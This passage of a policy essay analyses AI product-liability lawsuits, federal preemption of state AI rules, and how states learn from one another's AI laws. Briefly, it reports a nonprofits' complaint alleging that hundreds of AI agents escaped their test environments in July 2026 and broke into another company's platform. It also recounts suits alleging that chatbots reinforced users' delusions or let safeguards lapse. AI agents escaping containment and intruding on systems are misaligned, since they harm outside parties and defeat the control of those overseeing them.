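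Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida filed a similar suit, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

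Most of these attorneys general are Republicans, so a broad preemption clause would stop lawsuits by members of the party that has pushed hardest for preemption. Their deception claims resemble the ones that survived preemption in *Cipollone*, because the duty not to mislead customers applies to every business.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute about business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence.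 No company had responded by the next day.

The complaint draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Under this statute a judge can order a company to stop a practice or return customers' money, but can't award damages. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits could argue that they had to spend money responding to the danger, an argument California's supreme court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. Showing that the companies are breaking the law will be harder, since no statute expressly forbids building a superintelligent system.

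The nonprofits' suit is also the one that best supports the argument for preemption. The judge would have to decide which models are too advanced for anyone to build, and the order would in effect bind the whole country, whereas a jury in *Raine* would decide whether one company should have done more to protect one boy. Congress could reasonably reserve the decision about which models can be built for a federal body, if it created one with the power to make it. But a preemption clause could take that decision away from state judges without blocking the Raines' claims.

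### How a court would read a federal AI law

The cases on cigarettes, pesticides and medical devices suggest four things to look for in any federal AI bill.

Whether a federal ban on state AI rules blocks injury suits depends first on its wording. A ban on state "requirements" probably covers them, as the Supreme Court's ruling in *Durnell* shows, while a ban on state laws and regulations may not. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 used the words "any law or regulation", as Bullock quotes it, which seem not to cover lawsuits. But its exception for general laws listed civil liability among the requirements that a state could impose only if it treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. A company could have cited that list as evidence that Congress meant to cover lawsuits.

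It also matters whether a federal body has made a decision about the specific product or warning. Monsanto won because the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning. A more general regulation can also block a lawsuit. In *Durnell*, the Court repeated an example from *Bates* in which a regulation requires a pesticide to carry the word "CAUTION", so a lawsuit demanding "DANGER" would fail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't approve models or their warnings, so a company would have little basis for using the center's voluntary tests to block a lawsuit.

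Monsanto also had to use the label that the EPA approved. An AI developer that can write and revise its own safety plan is less constrained, and nothing in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act stops it from adding a warning at any time. Even a licensing system might not restrict changes to the product as device approval does, because a developer may change a chatbot's behavior every few weeks, while a catheter can stay the same for years. If the developer needs no permission for those changes, it can't easily argue that federal law forced it to sell the version that hurt someone.

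A savings clause can expressly protect lawsuits, but under *Geier* a company may still argue that a particular verdict would obstruct a federal policy. Courts sometimes protect injured people even without a clear clause. The federal government has exclusive control over nuclear safety, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that federal law did not bar a $10 million punitive award under Oklahoma law over a worker's contamination with plutonium. The majority found it hard to believe that Congress would silently take away every remedy from people hurt by radiation. That reasoning would help plaintiffs if Congress passed an AI law that didn't address lawsuits, but not if the law clearly barred them.

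### One family under four federal laws

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the wording of the preemption law. A 16-year-old talks to a chatbot for hours every day and then kills himself. The developer's own tests had shown that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, but it told neither users nor parents. His family sues over the missing warning, claiming also that the safeguards were badly designed and that an advertisement calling the chatbot "safe for teens" was deceptive. They also learn that the developer had switched off a feature that ended conversations about self-harm.

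| The family's claim | Moratorium on all state "requirements" | Federal approval of each model, with a ceiling | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gave no warning | Fails | Fails if the agency judged this risk, otherwise disputed | Survives | Survives |
| The safeguards were badly designed | Fails | Fails if the agency approved the design | Survives | Survives |
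| The advertisement was deceptive | Disputed | Probably survives unless the agency approved the wording | Survives | Survives |
| The developer switched off a safeguard | Fails | Survives if federal approval required the safeguard | Survives | Survives |

Under a moratorium on every state requirement for AI models, the warning claim fails because it depends on a state duty. The family can't bring a parallel claim either, because there is no matching federal duty. The deception claim might survive, because the duty not to lie isn't specific to AI. The family may not be able to wait for the moratorium to end. California generally gives families two years to sue over a death, so a five-year moratorium would outlast that period unless Congress or the state extended the deadline.

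The family would have had a better chance under the actual House text. Toymakers also have to warn parents about hidden dangers, so the duty to warn is general and probably fits the exception. The developer would argue that the family can't show equal treatment because no comparable product without AI holds long conversations with teenagers. That argument is weak, but rejecting it could take years of appeals.

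With federal approval and a ceiling, the result depends on what the agency examined. If it studied long conversations and decided that no warning was necessary, the warning claim fails under *Durnell*. The design claim fails too if the preemption clause covers safety generally, as the one for medical devices does. If the agency tested only whether the model could help someone build a weapon or hack a power grid, the family could still sue on the narrow reading of *Durnell*, because no federal official judged the risk of suicide. On the broad reading, approval of the model would protect the developer.

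If the approval required the feature that was switched off, the family would still have a good claim over it, since state law would then be enforcing a federal duty. A claim that the developer hid its test results from the agency would conflict with *Buckman*, which bars state suits over fraud on a federal agency. Losing the other claims might be a fair exchange for a review that could have prevented the boy's death, but a very bad one if the agency never examined the danger that killed him.

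The FRONTIER Act would leave all the family's claims in place because they rest on general state law that the act preserves. Filing a report with the Commerce Department would not count as federal approval of a warning.

The harder case under that bill would arise if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, and the victims' families argued that the developer should have publicly warned how easily people could get around its safeguards. The developer would answer that this is a state duty to disclose catastrophic risk, and that Congress wanted such sensitive details to go to the government. The savings clause should protect the families' suit, because a duty to warn is part of general law. But *Geier* gives the developer a serious argument, so Congress should say in the bill that suits for damages survive even when they concern a catastrophic risk.

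Under a federal floor, the family keeps every claim and may gain an easier one. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence or as evidence of it, so a developer that ignored a federal duty to warn would have little defense on that point. If the developer had obeyed the federal rule, the jury could consider that but still find that it should have done more. But the floor would have to let developers add to the federal warning. If federal law fixed the exact words, as it does for generic drugs, a developer could argue that it was impossible to obey both federal and state law.

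### When a user commits the crime

The White House recommendations of March 2026 ask Congress not to let states penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, which would take away claims based on that conduct. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers.

Two lawsuits over deaths in Connecticut show what this could mean. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit, in California state court, concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. His estate filed a separate federal suit over his suicide, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it for the state case, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The killing was a crime by a third party and the suicide was not, so if Congress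 turned the recommendation into a ban on damages, Adams's estate could lose its claim while Soelberg's estate kept its own.

The recommendation has a sensible purpose. Nobody would hold the maker of a word processor responsible for a fraudster's letters. A developer that had to pay for every crime its users committed would probably make its models refuse many legitimate requests, including questions from doctors about poisons and from engineers about security flaws. The criminal is also usually the most to blame.

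State law already limits this liability, because a company is generally not responsible for a crime it had no reason to expect. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI is right, it has a good defense under state law, even without federal preemption.

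A federal ban would matter most when the developer knew of the danger. A company with specific information about a dangerous user can often prevent the harm more easily than the victim can. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, among other claims. Under that doctrine, someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it can be liable for the result, as when a car owner lends the keys to a drunk friend. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot reinforced his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended his account and that, within about a week of her suit, a judge ordered the company to keep it locked.

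Congress passed a similar law for guns in 2005. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit. It has exceptions for negligent entrustment, for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, and for some design defects. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception and obtained a $73 million settlement in 2022 from the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle. The White House recommendation has no such exceptions, although Congress could add them.

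For frontier models, the recommendation would shield developers from liability for some of the worst possible disasters. A biological weapons attack, for example, is unlawful conduct by a third party. The attacker couldn't compensate thousands of victims, and the developer controls the safeguards that might have stopped him. Since liability deters harm by falling on those who can still reduce the danger, this is a poor case for giving developers immunity.

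The recommendation also works poorly for agents. When a model breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, as the nonprofits say happened in July, there may be no human third party to blame. A court should then attribute the conduct to the developer or whoever deployed the agent, but a loosely drafted clause would make it easier for developers to argue otherwise. The word "penalize" is also ambiguous, because it might cover only fines and punitive damages or also money for a victim's medical bills. Congress should make its meaning clear, given the four decades of litigation over the word "requirement".

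### Bills on liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which takes the opposite approach. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give people stronger protection.

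For the hypothetical family, the bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product. It would also give them a federal claim that a ban on state law would not remove. Patients with approved medical devices have no such claim. Congress could include a claim like this in a bargain that gives developers one national set of safety rules and leaves injured people a way to recover their losses.

The bill has drawbacks. Strict liability for a general-purpose model could be very broad, because people use the same model for homework, medical questions and computer code. Developers might delay improvements while a suit is pending, as device makers did in the data that Galasso and Luo studied. A small developer might leave the market rather than face claims it could not afford to defend, even if it would have won them.

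Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower protection in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its known limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. Shielding developers in these cases makes some sense, because a doctor can check an answer before acting on it, and the patient can still sue the doctor. The bill would not affect suits over a teenager's use of a chatbot at home.

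Both bills will expire with the current Congress unless they pass first.

### What lawsuits can't do

Even if every claim survives preemption, plaintiffs have to prove that the model caused the harm. This is hard when many users were already ill or in distress. Suppose 10 people in a large group of troubled users would have died without a chatbot, and 14 die with it. The chatbot caused four deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular death is 4 in 14, or 29%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so on these figures alone every family would lose. The statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of deaths.

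Conversation logs can partly make up for this weakness. A family may have every word that passed between their child and a chatbot, whereas a farmer with cancer has no record of what Roundup did inside his body. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. A jury can read such exchanges and judge whether the chatbot changed what the child believed. Tracing a biological attack to one model would be much harder if the attacker had used several and deleted his accounts.

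A more basic problem is that a disaster could cause more damage than a developer can pay for. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Consider a developer worth $200 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and halves the risk would save the public $10 billion but the developer only $1 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives the developer too little reason to buy it.

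Liability for small harms therefore works much better than liability for catastrophes. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It capped what the industry would have to pay but required reactor operators to carry insurance, and later made them contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund for AI could at least guarantee victims some money. It would need to be paired with safety rules, because a company whose losses are capped has less reason to prevent harm.

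Courts are also slow compared with AI development. *Garcia* lasted about 15 months and ended without a verdict. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in several of the suicide cases, from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had decided whether it was defective. The judge in the stalking case acted within days, but the order only required keeping one account locked. Judges will move far more cautiously before ordering five of the world's largest technology companies to stop their main line of research.

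Lawsuits can still change a company's behavior before trial. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending. These changes can't be credited to lawsuits alone, because legislators and journalists were also pressing the companies.

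The best reason to preserve these suits may be that they uncover internal documents. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act rely largely on developers to describe the risks of their own models, and both focus on catastrophes. A plaintiff in a suicide case can demand test results, user complaints and messages in which employees argued about a release date. Those records could show whether a company knew its safeguards failed in long conversations, something no federal law requires it to report.

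*Garcia* settled before a trial could reveal what Character.AI and Google knew. The public has a better chance of seeing such evidence in the 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, because the families can share what they find and OpenAI would have to settle with all of them to avoid a trial. A federal law that barred the families' claims at the outset would also end their right to demand company documents, even if it left every federal reporting duty in force.

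## What states learn from one another's rules

Lawsuits can show what one company knew about a danger. State rules can also provide information, because other states can see how a rule works before copying it. A federal ban on state rules may therefore leave the country with less knowledge as well as less protection. How much knowledge is lost depends on whether states learn from each other, and the evidence on that is mixed.

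### Oklahoma's ice law

The idea of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma began requiring ice companies to get a license, and a state commission could refuse one where existing plants met the demand. New State Ice, which had a license, sued Ernest Liebmann for building a plant in Oklahoma City without one. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the licensing rule, but Brandeis argued that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies and spare the rest of the country the risk.

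Brandeis objected to judges who blocked experiments, not to Congress. He thought both "the States and the nation" needed the power to experiment, so his dissent is weaker support for state autonomy than people often assume.

The ice law was a rather poor experiment. It protected existing companies from competition, and Brandeis acknowledged that it was designed to foster monopoly. The main evidence that it worked was testimony that ice delivery to rural areas had grown since 1925, which might have happened anyway. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators in five more states introduced bills to make ice a public utility. Meanwhile, the average price of an electric refrigerator fell from $425 in 1925 to $245 in 1931, so refrigerators were about to make ice regulation irrelevant.

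### Why states wait for someone else

If a policy fails in the first state to try it, that state's residents bear the consequences and may vote out the governor. Other states can wait and copy the policy if it succeeds, without taking that risk. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, developed this argument into a theory of why politicians who want to be reelected experiment too little.

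Suppose a policy costs $10 million to try, has a 30% chance of working, and is worth $40 million to any state that uses it if it works. A state acting alone should try it, because the expected benefit is $12 million. But if a neighbor is already trying its own version, a state that waits can expect the same $12 million without spending anything. Trying a second version would raise the chance that at least one works to 51%, giving the second state an expected benefit of $20.4 million, or $10.4 million after costs. Each state would therefore rather wait for the other, even though the two together would gain $20.8 million if both tried and only $14 million if one did.

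The politics of welfare reform in the 1990s partly fit this theory. Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann, in *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, found that governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, presumably because they had more to lose. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking reelection.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) lets states choose what kind of policy to try, a choice that earlier models mostly left out. In the model, two states want somewhat different policies. Each picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. Each then keeps its own policy or copies the other's, and copying is less attractive the further the other state's policy is from what it wanted.

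The two states would do best together if both chose policies closer to the middle, so that either could use whichever policy succeeded. But if they want fairly similar things, each is tempted to let the other experiment and then copy the result. Each therefore picks a policy that the other would dislike copying, even if it somewhat dislikes that policy itself. If they want almost the same thing, a state would have to choose a policy it dislikes too much to deter copying, so only one state experiments. If they want very different things, both experiment but learn little that they can use. Without a central government, states learn most from each other when their preferences differ enough that both experiment, but not so much that they can't use each other's results.

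States may ignore what would be useful elsewhere when they write their laws. As Callander told Andrews (2015): "I choose a policy that fits me perfectly". It seems unlikely that many legislatures deliberately make their laws unattractive to neighbors, since governors with national ambitions usually like being copied.

Callander and Harstad also found that the prospect of a later federal rule can encourage states to experiment. If states expect the federal government to eventually impose one policy on all of them, each has a reason to develop a successful policy and keep it moderate enough to be chosen. Callander gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, for which Congress drew on Massachusetts's health insurance reform under Governor Mitt Romney. But under a single rule, a state may have to give up a policy that worked well for its own residents.

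This is a good argument for preempting state laws late. A ten-year moratorium would have ended the contest before most states had entered it. But the model assumes that everyone can see which experiments succeeded, which is often false.

### Whether states copy what works

States copy each other's policies for several reasons, and only learning depends on whether the policy worked. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes learning from competition and imitation. States adopted lotteries partly to compete with neighboring states where their residents were buying tickets. Legislators may also imitate states run by their own party whether or not a policy has succeeded, which can let bad ideas spread.

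The best evidence of learning comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997. It gave states federal money and considerable freedom to design their programs. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, compared pairs of states each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one changed its program to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and legislatures paid more attention to success than agencies did. States also tended to copy those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

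These were unusually good conditions for learning, because every state had the same goal and could compare how many children had insurance. The states were also working within a federal program, so the study supports federal laws that give states choices at least as much as it supports leaving states alone.

Learning also takes time. In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden compare two responses to COVID-19. After California issued a stay-at-home order in March 2020, most other states followed in just over two weeks, too soon for anyone to know how well such orders worked. Mask mandates spread over several months. One study estimated that mandates in 15 states had prevented 230,000 to 450,000 cases by late May, and some governors who had opposed mandates changed their minds.

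Party loyalty has become a bigger obstacle to this kind of learning. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades. Until the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had done so, but since 2000 it has been whether states controlled by the same party have. On a common scale, party control scored 0.64 in the 2010s for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers, compared with 0.42 for geography.

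Voters' opinions explain little of the influence of party control. When DellaVigna and Kim accounted for how similar voters' policy views were and how many people moved between states, that influence barely changed. Party control can lead states to refuse policies that would help their residents, as happened with Medicaid. The Affordable Care Act offered states at least 90% of the cost of covering more poor adults, but many Republican states refused, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined.

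Party control mattered both for policies that economists had found effective and for those they had not. The results suggest that a good policy from California may now be less likely to spread to Texas, and vice versa, but they are mostly descriptive and do not show that states ignore success altogether.

### What data breach laws taught

Data breach laws show that a policy can spread well before anyone measures its effect. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Two years later, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. It informed about 110,000 people in other states only after a public outcry. Legislators elsewhere could see that California's law gave Californians information that their own residents lacked, and nearly every state had a similar law by 2010.

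States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, which allowed researchers to test whether the laws worked. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft reports in states with and without a law between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had put the effect below 2%.

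The effect is uncertain because many victims never learn how a thief got their data, and because a company that has to notify customers in one state may notify everyone. Still, the study was possible only because states acted at different times. If Congress had barred state breach laws in 2003, or imposed a single national law that year, nobody could have made the comparison.

### Who designs the experiments

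Most state legislators have small staffs and little time, so they rarely design new policies from scratch. Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2021) that networks of outside organizations do much of this work, and that the usual account of states as policy laboratories overlooks their role. These groups develop proposals and promote them in many states at once. The conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, for example, helped spread "Stand Your Ground" self-defense laws by distributing model bills.

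Such groups partly solve Rose-Ackerman's problem, because they can pay to develop a policy once and then offer it to fifty states. But they choose policies that their members and donors already favor, and they have little reason to publicize failures, so their lobbying can lead states to try many policies without learning much from them.

### How California's smog rules became national

California's car emission rules are probably the best example of a state experiment that the whole country learned from. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in Pasadena, showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. In 1960 California passed a law requiring exhaust controls once a state board had certified at least two working devices.

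Carmakers said in early 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June, California's board certified four devices made by other companies, so the state's requirement would apply to 1966 models. The carmakers soon found they could meet the deadline with their own technology. The first federal standards, for 1968 models, largely followed California's.

The rule had shown that carmakers could cut emissions sooner than they claimed, which federal officials could not easily have learned by asking them. When Congress overrode state emission standards in 1967, it let California seek waivers to keep setting stricter ones, and in 1977 it allowed other states to adopt California's standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could cope with two standards but not more.

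Three conditions that made this experiment work are mostly missing from frontier AI. Los Angeles had such bad smog that California had reason to act even if every other state copied its rules and contributed nothing. Anyone could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. The state board tested the devices itself, so it did not have to rely on carmakers to say what was possible.

### What became of SB 1047

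California's first major frontier safety bill, SB 1047, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, have a way to shut their models down, and get an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a threshold based on size would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings.

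Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which became the core of SB 53, which he signed that September. But SB 53 also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 applies to it too. The new law differed mainly in demanding much less of developers. The experts may have persuaded him, but the change looks at least as much like the result of bargaining over what companies would accept.

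New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an earlier version that would have barred the release of models posing "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. The final version dropped that ban and moved closer to SB 53.

Several provisions have now appeared in more than one place:

| Provision | Earlier appearance | Later appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ calculations | President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE Act |
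| Published safety plan | Voluntary company policies, SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | European privacy law, federal cybersecurity law, SB 1047 | RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act |
| Annual outside audit | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act |
| Duty of care to prevent catastrophes | SB 1047 | Senate draft of September 2026 |

Similar wording doesn't prove that one legislature copied another, since both may have borrowed from the same older law. But judging by the table, SB 1047 seems to have had more influence than its veto would suggest. The state laws left out two of its strictest provisions, the audit and the duty of care, but both reappeared in later federal proposals.

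Nobody had tested any of these provisions on frontier AI when legislators first borrowed them. The computing threshold, for example, began as a rough guess about which future models might be dangerous. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. Legislators copied it because it was available and companies already understood it, not because anyone had shown that models above it were more dangerous.

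The spread of frontier safety laws also fits the party pattern. DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a policy introduced in California would spread. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly to other western states, and under those of the 2010s, mainly to Democratic states in the Northeast and on the West Coast. New York and Illinois, which followed California on frontier safety, both have Democratic governors and legislatures. Three states are too few to prove much, and Republican states have passed many AI laws on other subjects.

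Outside groups were active on both sides. The AI safety advocacy group Encode cosponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. In November 2025, a political group backed by AI investors made Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, its first target when he ran for Congress. This is the risk Rose-Ackerman described, since a politician who goes first can attract well-funded opponents long before anyone knows whether the policy works.

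State legislators learned from one another which provisions could pass, which ones governors would veto, and what companies would tolerate. That knowledge is politically useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the laws make anyone safer.

### Colorado's untested law

Colorado went further than any other state in regulating AI used for important decisions about people. Its 2024 law covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a place at school or medical care. It would have required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and would have required assessments of the risk of bias. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations about its scope.

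Colorado's law came out of a working group of legislators from many states, but Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas narrowed its version until it mainly banned intentional misuse. That August, Colorado's legislators met to revise their law but could agree only to delay it until June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

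States can learn something from a law before it takes effect. Companies preparing for Colorado's rules had to work out which systems the rules covered and what the paperwork would cost, and legislators heard their complaints. Those complaints may have been justified, but the companies making the estimates also wanted the law repealed. Nobody got to compare the estimates with actual compliance costs or find out whether the assessments would have caught biased software. Virginia and Texas had no results to judge Colorado's approach by, so they rejected it on the basis of its text and its politics.

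States learned more from a weaker law in New York City because it took effect. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so outsiders can't tell how many were breaking it. States drafting similar laws can learn from this and close that loophole.

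### What states are measuring

Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's emergency office to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents that companies report to it. The summaries will help, but they cannot show whether the law prevents incidents, because nobody has comparable figures from before it and a company that looks harder for problems will report more of them.

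Comparing California with other states won't solve this, because one state's rule can change the frontier models sold in all of them. Suppose SB 53 leads a developer to add a safeguard that prevents half of all serious incidents. The developer sells the same model everywhere, so incidents fall by half in Texas as well as California, and a comparison between the two states shows no effect.

Local uses of AI are much easier to study. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. A researcher could compare shoplifting or wrongful accusations there with those in a similar city. Hung objects that the proposed ten-year moratorium would have ruled out such experiments even if they conflicted with no federal law.

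Utah has done the most to build measurement into its AI policy. In 2024 it created an "AI Learning Laboratory" that can temporarily relax state rules for a company in exchange for safeguards and information about the results. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of drug. The trial could show how often the system and the doctors disagree, although 250 cases are too few to detect rare but deadly mistakes. If a mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that none will appear in the first 250.

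### Keeping experiments under a federal law

Congress can set national rules without ending state experiments, but the usual designs preserve different kinds.

A sunset, which makes preemption expire after a fixed period, lets states experiment later but produces no evidence about alternatives in the meantime. After three years without state rules, Congress would know only how the federal rule had worked. Congress repeatedly renewed the internet tax ban, which suggests that a temporary ban may become permanent without anyone having learned much.

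A federal floor lets states test stricter rules right away but not looser ones, so Congress could not learn from the states whether one of its requirements was useless. It also leaves companies that sell nationwide facing many different standards.

Waivers are more flexible, because a federal agency can let a state go further than the national rule or try something different. The arrangement for cars limits companies to two standards while leaving one state free to experiment, so it also suits frontier models fairly well. But it depends on the agency being willing to grant waivers. The FDA granted few exemptions for medical devices, and California's car waivers have changed with the party in the White House. Congress could reduce this dependence by letting a state rule take effect unless the agency shows within a few months that the rule conflicts with federal law.

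Too many waivers can also cause trouble, because they can fundamentally change a program without a vote in Congress. *The Promise and Peril of Executive Federalism* (2006) describes a "gusher" of waivers that transformed Medicaid under Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush.

Before 1996, federal officials often let states change their welfare rules only if the states agreed to a rigorous evaluation. Minnesota, for example, randomly assigned families to its new program or the old one, and researchers found that the new one raised employment and reduced poverty among long-term recipients. Congress could attach a similar condition to AI waivers. Random assignment would be feasible for hiring software or a school chatbot, where some users can get the new protection before others. For frontier models, a state could instead require companies to run the same safety tests before and after they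 add a safeguard, and to publish the results in a form other states could use.
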